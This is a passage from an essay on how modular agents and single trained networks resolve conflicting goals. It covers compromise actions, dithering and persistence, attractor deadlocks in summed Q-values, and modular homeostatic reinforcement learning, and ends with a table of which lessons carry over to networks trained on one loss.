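$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial k} = \sum_o p_o\, b_o - b_{\text{right}}$$

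where $p_o$ is the network's probability for option $o$, $b_o$ is B's score for that option, and $b_{\text{right}}$ is B's score for the right answer. Training raises $k$ if B scores the right answer above its average score for the options, weighted by the network's probabilities. It lowers $k$ in the opposite case, and stops when the two balance over all the examples. If someone tripled B's output, further training would tend to shrink it again. The impossibility argument assumes that the modules' values have no common scale, whereas training on one loss gives them one.

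But training calibrates that scale only for the conflicts it includes. In the maze network, for example, the cheese and the corner were always close together during training, so training hardly constrained the balance between them. Steering can also disrupt the scale, because it changes the strength of one influence without retraining the rest. The units problem therefore carries over to unfamiliar conflicts and edited networks, even if the conflicting influences belong to a single blended computation.

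### Compromise

An agent that first picks a goal and then an action can miss an action that serves two goals fairly well. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, gives the example of an animal that has food to the west worth 0.8, and food and water to the east worth 0.6 each. If hunger and thirst are equally urgent and nothing else matters, an animal that follows the single best prospect goes west, while one that adds up the prospects in each direction goes east, where the total is 1.2.

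Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes a detailed simulation in which Tyrrell compared five mechanisms, including Maes's network. Bryson later used the same simulation. A small animal had to find food and water, escape predators, avoid other hazards, keep clean, sleep at home and reproduce. Its score was the number of times it mated in its life. Tyrrell checked the results in four versions of the world. One version tripled the noise in the animal's navigation and halved the size of the map it remembered.

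The best mechanism was Tyrrell's own extension of a network by Rosenblatt and Payton. Every need sends activation down through the network, which chooses only at the level of individual actions, by picking the most active one. An action that serves two needs can therefore beat the best action for either need alone. Maes's network did particularly badly. One of its faults was that it didn't favour actions that satisfy a need immediately, such as eating, over actions that only lead up to them.

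Tyrrell's mechanism combined preferences before the final winner-take-all choice. It treated the strongest support for an action and the strongest opposition to it separately, which worked significantly better than simply adding the preferences. The result supports combining preferences over letting one need decide, but it doesn't support combining them by adding scores.

Bryson then reported better results in the same environment from a design that pursues one goal at a time, without compromise actions. More important goals can interrupt the current one, but otherwise the animal ignores much of its surroundings. Bryson argues that this design is simpler and so makes intelligent behaviour easier to develop. The two hand-built systems differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compromise, but it does show that an agent can do well without compromise actions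 in a world full of conflicting goals.

Combining preferences helps most when some action is acceptable for several goals and the agent has a score for every action. If module A output only "left" and module B only "right", no rule could determine from those outputs that the middle is acceptable for both. A network that outputs logits scores every option, so it can find compromises whether or not the scores come from separate parts.

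The form of the output also matters. Suppose a network learns to steer from drivers who pass a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half. If it outputs a single steering angle and is trained on squared error, it will learn the average angle and drive into the tree. If it instead scores left, straight and right separately, it can give "straight" a low score. Brooks's robot added movements rather than scores for movements, so it had a similar problem when the pull of a goal and the push of a wall cancelled out.

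### Dithering and persistence

An agent *dithers* when it keeps switching between goals and makes little progress on any of them. Suppose an animal is at a berry bush, with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9, and the nearest water is ten steps away. Each bite lowers hunger by 2, each sip lowers thirst by 2, and each step raises both by 0.1. If the animal always serves the greater need, it takes one bite, which lowers hunger to 8, and leaves for the water. It arrives with hunger at 9 and thirst at 10, takes one sip and turns back. When it reaches the bush, hunger is 10 and thirst is 9 again, so it can repeat this journey forever without lasting benefit.

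The usual remedy is *persistence*, giving the current activity an advantage over competing activities. If the animal ate until its hunger was 0, then walked to the water and drank its fill, it would end with hunger at 1 and thirst at 0. In Bryson's architecture, a plan normally continues until it reaches its goal or none of its steps can run. Persistence alone would make an agent slow to respond to danger, but the program checks the most important drives on every cycle, so the animal can still abandon a meal to escape a predator.

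Changing how quickly needs return also affects switching. *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents* describes a simulated agent with three targets. Reaching one satisfies the corresponding subagent, and the satisfaction wears off gradually, so the agent moves on to another target and comes back later, sometimes travelling in a circuit and sometimes backtracking.

Persistence can also come from the arbitration rule. *Why Subagents?* describes a committee that accepts a change only if it leaves no member worse off. If one member prefers pepperoni and another prefers mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever it already has. The essay also explains that such a committee can represent any consistent set of preferences. An observer therefore can't infer that a system contains a committee just because it sticks with what it has.

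Dithering doesn't require separate parts either. A single blended policy can dither if it makes a new choice at every step and progress towards one goal weakens that goal's influence, as eating did in the example. The maze network has no memory and chooses anew at each step, but its attraction to cheese appears to be stronger when the cheese is closer. A step towards the cheese would then make another such step more likely, which has the same effect as persistence. A language model can persist because a plan it has written down influences what it writes next.

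Reinforcement learning discourages dithering when dithering delays or prevents reward in training. A network may still dither in situations where training never penalized switching, so the lesson about dithering carries over with little change.

### Values that assume future control

Modules often report *Q-values*. A Q-value is the total future reward that a learner predicts if the agent takes a certain action now, with later rewards counting for less. The prediction depends on who will choose the later actions. Two common learning rules make different assumptions about this. They move module $i$'s Q-value towards one of these targets:

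$$\text{Q-learning: } r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $r_i$ is the module's reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Q-learning assumes that the next action will be the best one for this module, whereas Sarsa uses the action that the whole agent takes. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies agents that choose the action with the highest total Q-value across modules. The agent's behaviour becomes the best possible overall if every module uses Sarsa, but not if the modules use Q-learning.

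*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent that adds up its modules' values can wait forever. Suppose each of two modules has a goal worth 1, and at each step the agent can either wait or reach one of the goals, which ends the run. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, each module's value for waiting is 0.9, because it is calculated as if the agent will reach that module's goal on the next step. Waiting therefore has a total of 1.8, while reaching either goal has a total of only 1, because it is worth nothing to the other module. The agent waits, and the totals are the same at every later step. The correct value of waiting one step is 0.9, because the agent can reach only one of the goals.

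Laroche and colleagues call such a situation an *attractor*. It resembles the old story of the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and water, but it doesn't depend on the goals being equally valuable. If they were worth 1 and 0.8, waiting would still have the highest total, at 1.62. Adding randomness to the agent's choices wouldn't correct the values.

Attractors also occur in navigation. Suppose three fruits lie two squares away to the north, east and west, and there is a wall to the south. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, so with $\gamma$ at 0.9 its total value is $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$, about 2.36. Walking into the wall leaves every fruit two squares away and has a total value of $3\gamma^2$, or 2.43, so the agent keeps walking into the wall.

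The team tested several remedies in a simplified version of Pac-Man, with one module for each of the 75 possible fruit locations.

| What each module assumes about later actions | Discount factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They will be the best ones for this module | 0.9 | The agent went to the centre and stayed there until a ghost came close |
| They will be the best ones for this module | 0.4 | Nearly optimal, but unstable when the rewards contained noise |
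| They will be random | 0.9 | The agent rarely ate all the fruit, because it kept too far from ghosts |
| They will be the ones the whole agent chooses | 0.9 | Nearly optimal, and robust to noise |

The last approach provably produces the best overall behaviour if every module has full information about the situation. The modules in the game had only partial information, so the proof did not apply, but the approach still worked well.

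The root of the problem is that each module takes its maximum before the agent adds the values together:

$$\sum_i \max_a Q_i(a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_i Q_i(a)$$

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every module. A network that learns one value for the total reward takes the maximum after adding everything up, so it doesn't make this mistake, though it could still get stuck for other reasons, such as wrong predictions. The lesson would carry over to a network with a separate output for each kind of reward if each output were trained on the assumption that it would control the agent, but not to a network that merely has conflicting influences.

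### One learner for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, found that separate learners also have some advantages, despite the failures described so far. Their simulated agent had to keep four internal levels, comparable to food and water, close to 5. The levels fell steadily unless the agent visited the right places on a grid, where each resource was concentrated in a different corner.

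One version was a single network that received one combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, one for each need, and the agent added their Q-values. Both versions had about 1.09 million weights, and every network had information about all four resources and levels.

The single network improved with a longer initial period of random exploration. The modular agent matched or outperformed the best single networks, even when only 1 per cent of its moves were random from the start. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between the modules provides exploration, because whichever module prevails takes the agent to places where the others would not have led it.

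They also tested a sudden change by fixing one of the levels at 20, a value the agents had never encountered, halfway through training. The modular agent kept regulating the other three levels, but the single network's control over them deteriorated and did not clearly recover.

The second result may have more to do with the reward formula than with modularity. The single network's reward was the reduction in

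$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^4}$$

where $h_i$ is a level and $h_i^*$ is its target. If only one level is off target, by 1, correcting it reduces $D$ by 1. With another level fixed 15 above its target, the same correction reduces $D$ from about 225.002 to 225, a reward of only 0.002. In the modular agent, each module had its own $D$, so the correction would still earn 1. If the fixed level stayed in the formula, the change almost eliminated the single network's reward for looking after the other needs. Training a single network on the plain sum of the modules' rewards would help to separate the effect of the formula from that of the architecture.

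The discount factor may also have helped the modular agent. Dulberg and colleagues chose 0.5 because it suited the single network best, but a low discount factor makes attractors less likely when modules use a form of Q-learning, as theirs did.

A later paper by the same team, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in various simulated environments. The modular agents still regulated their levels well as the number of needs increased. The team attributes the agents' robustness partly to the exploration the modules cause and partly to more efficient representations.

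No independent replication appears to have followed. In related work, *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* reports that a modular agent trained much faster than an undivided one. One module estimated the agent's situation and another the value of its actions, so the result supports building in a suitable division of labour rather than giving each need its own learner. *Reward Bases* describes a model that learns separate values for different types of reward and combines them flexibly, which does not require separate agents.

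In these experiments, the designers built the separate learners and gave them separate rewards, so the results don't imply that training will produce subagents just because they are useful. A single training run has no direct way to favour an advantage that appears only after an unforeseen change, because that advantage doesn't lower the loss on the current examples. Evolution can favour it, because animals that cope with many changes leave more descendants. The 2023 paper suggests that its findings may help to explain why people describe themselves as having "multiple selves", but even if that is right, it gives little reason to expect the same in a network.

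### What each lesson needs

The lessons that need only conflicting considerations and a single output transfer best, because they don't depend on how a network divides its work.

| Lesson | What it needs | Whether it applies to a network trained on one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every option makes compromise possible | Conflicting considerations and one output | Yes |
| An agent without persistence may dither | Conflicting considerations and a new choice at each step | Yes |
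| Changing one part's units changes the choice | Influences whose relative scale nothing has settled | Mainly in unfamiliar conflicts and after edits |
| Parts that assume future control can cause deadlock | Separate predictions of separate rewards | Only if designers train separate value outputs in this way |
| One learner for each need can improve exploration | Separate learners with separate rewards | Only if designers build them in |
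| Parts may exploit the system unless rules prevent it | Separate rewards or budgets | Only if some parts can gain at the system's expense |

The last lesson comes from agent economies, where a *parasite* earns money without improving the system's results, and agents *collude* when they enrich one another at the system's expense. Baum intended his property rights to make both unprofitable. The parts of an ordinary network have no accounts, so two units whose outputs cancel each other gain nothing from the arrangement, even though they may look like colluders.

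In shard theory's example, a health shard steers someone away from sweet shops. This comes closer to exploitation, because the shard gains control at a rival's expense without compensating it. Designers would have reason to worry about a part that protected its influence this way, but they would first need evidence that the network contained one.

A system built from separately trained models has separate rewards, scales and predictions from the start. The two teams' networks for the delivery robot might score actions on scales that differ a hundredfold. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues) addresses this problem for modules that different people wrote, with conflicting goals and incomparable rewards. If each network also scores actions as if it will control the robot from the next step on, the robot may stay still between the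 customer and the charger.

Combining language models also raises the units problem. Tripling one model's logits doesn't change which word it ranks highest, but it greatly increases that model's influence if a developer adds those logits to another model's. Training the combined system on one loss could set the scale, whereas a developer who connects finished models has to choose it. The lessons about parasites and property rights also apply to Economy of Minds, because its agents keep separate earnings during training.
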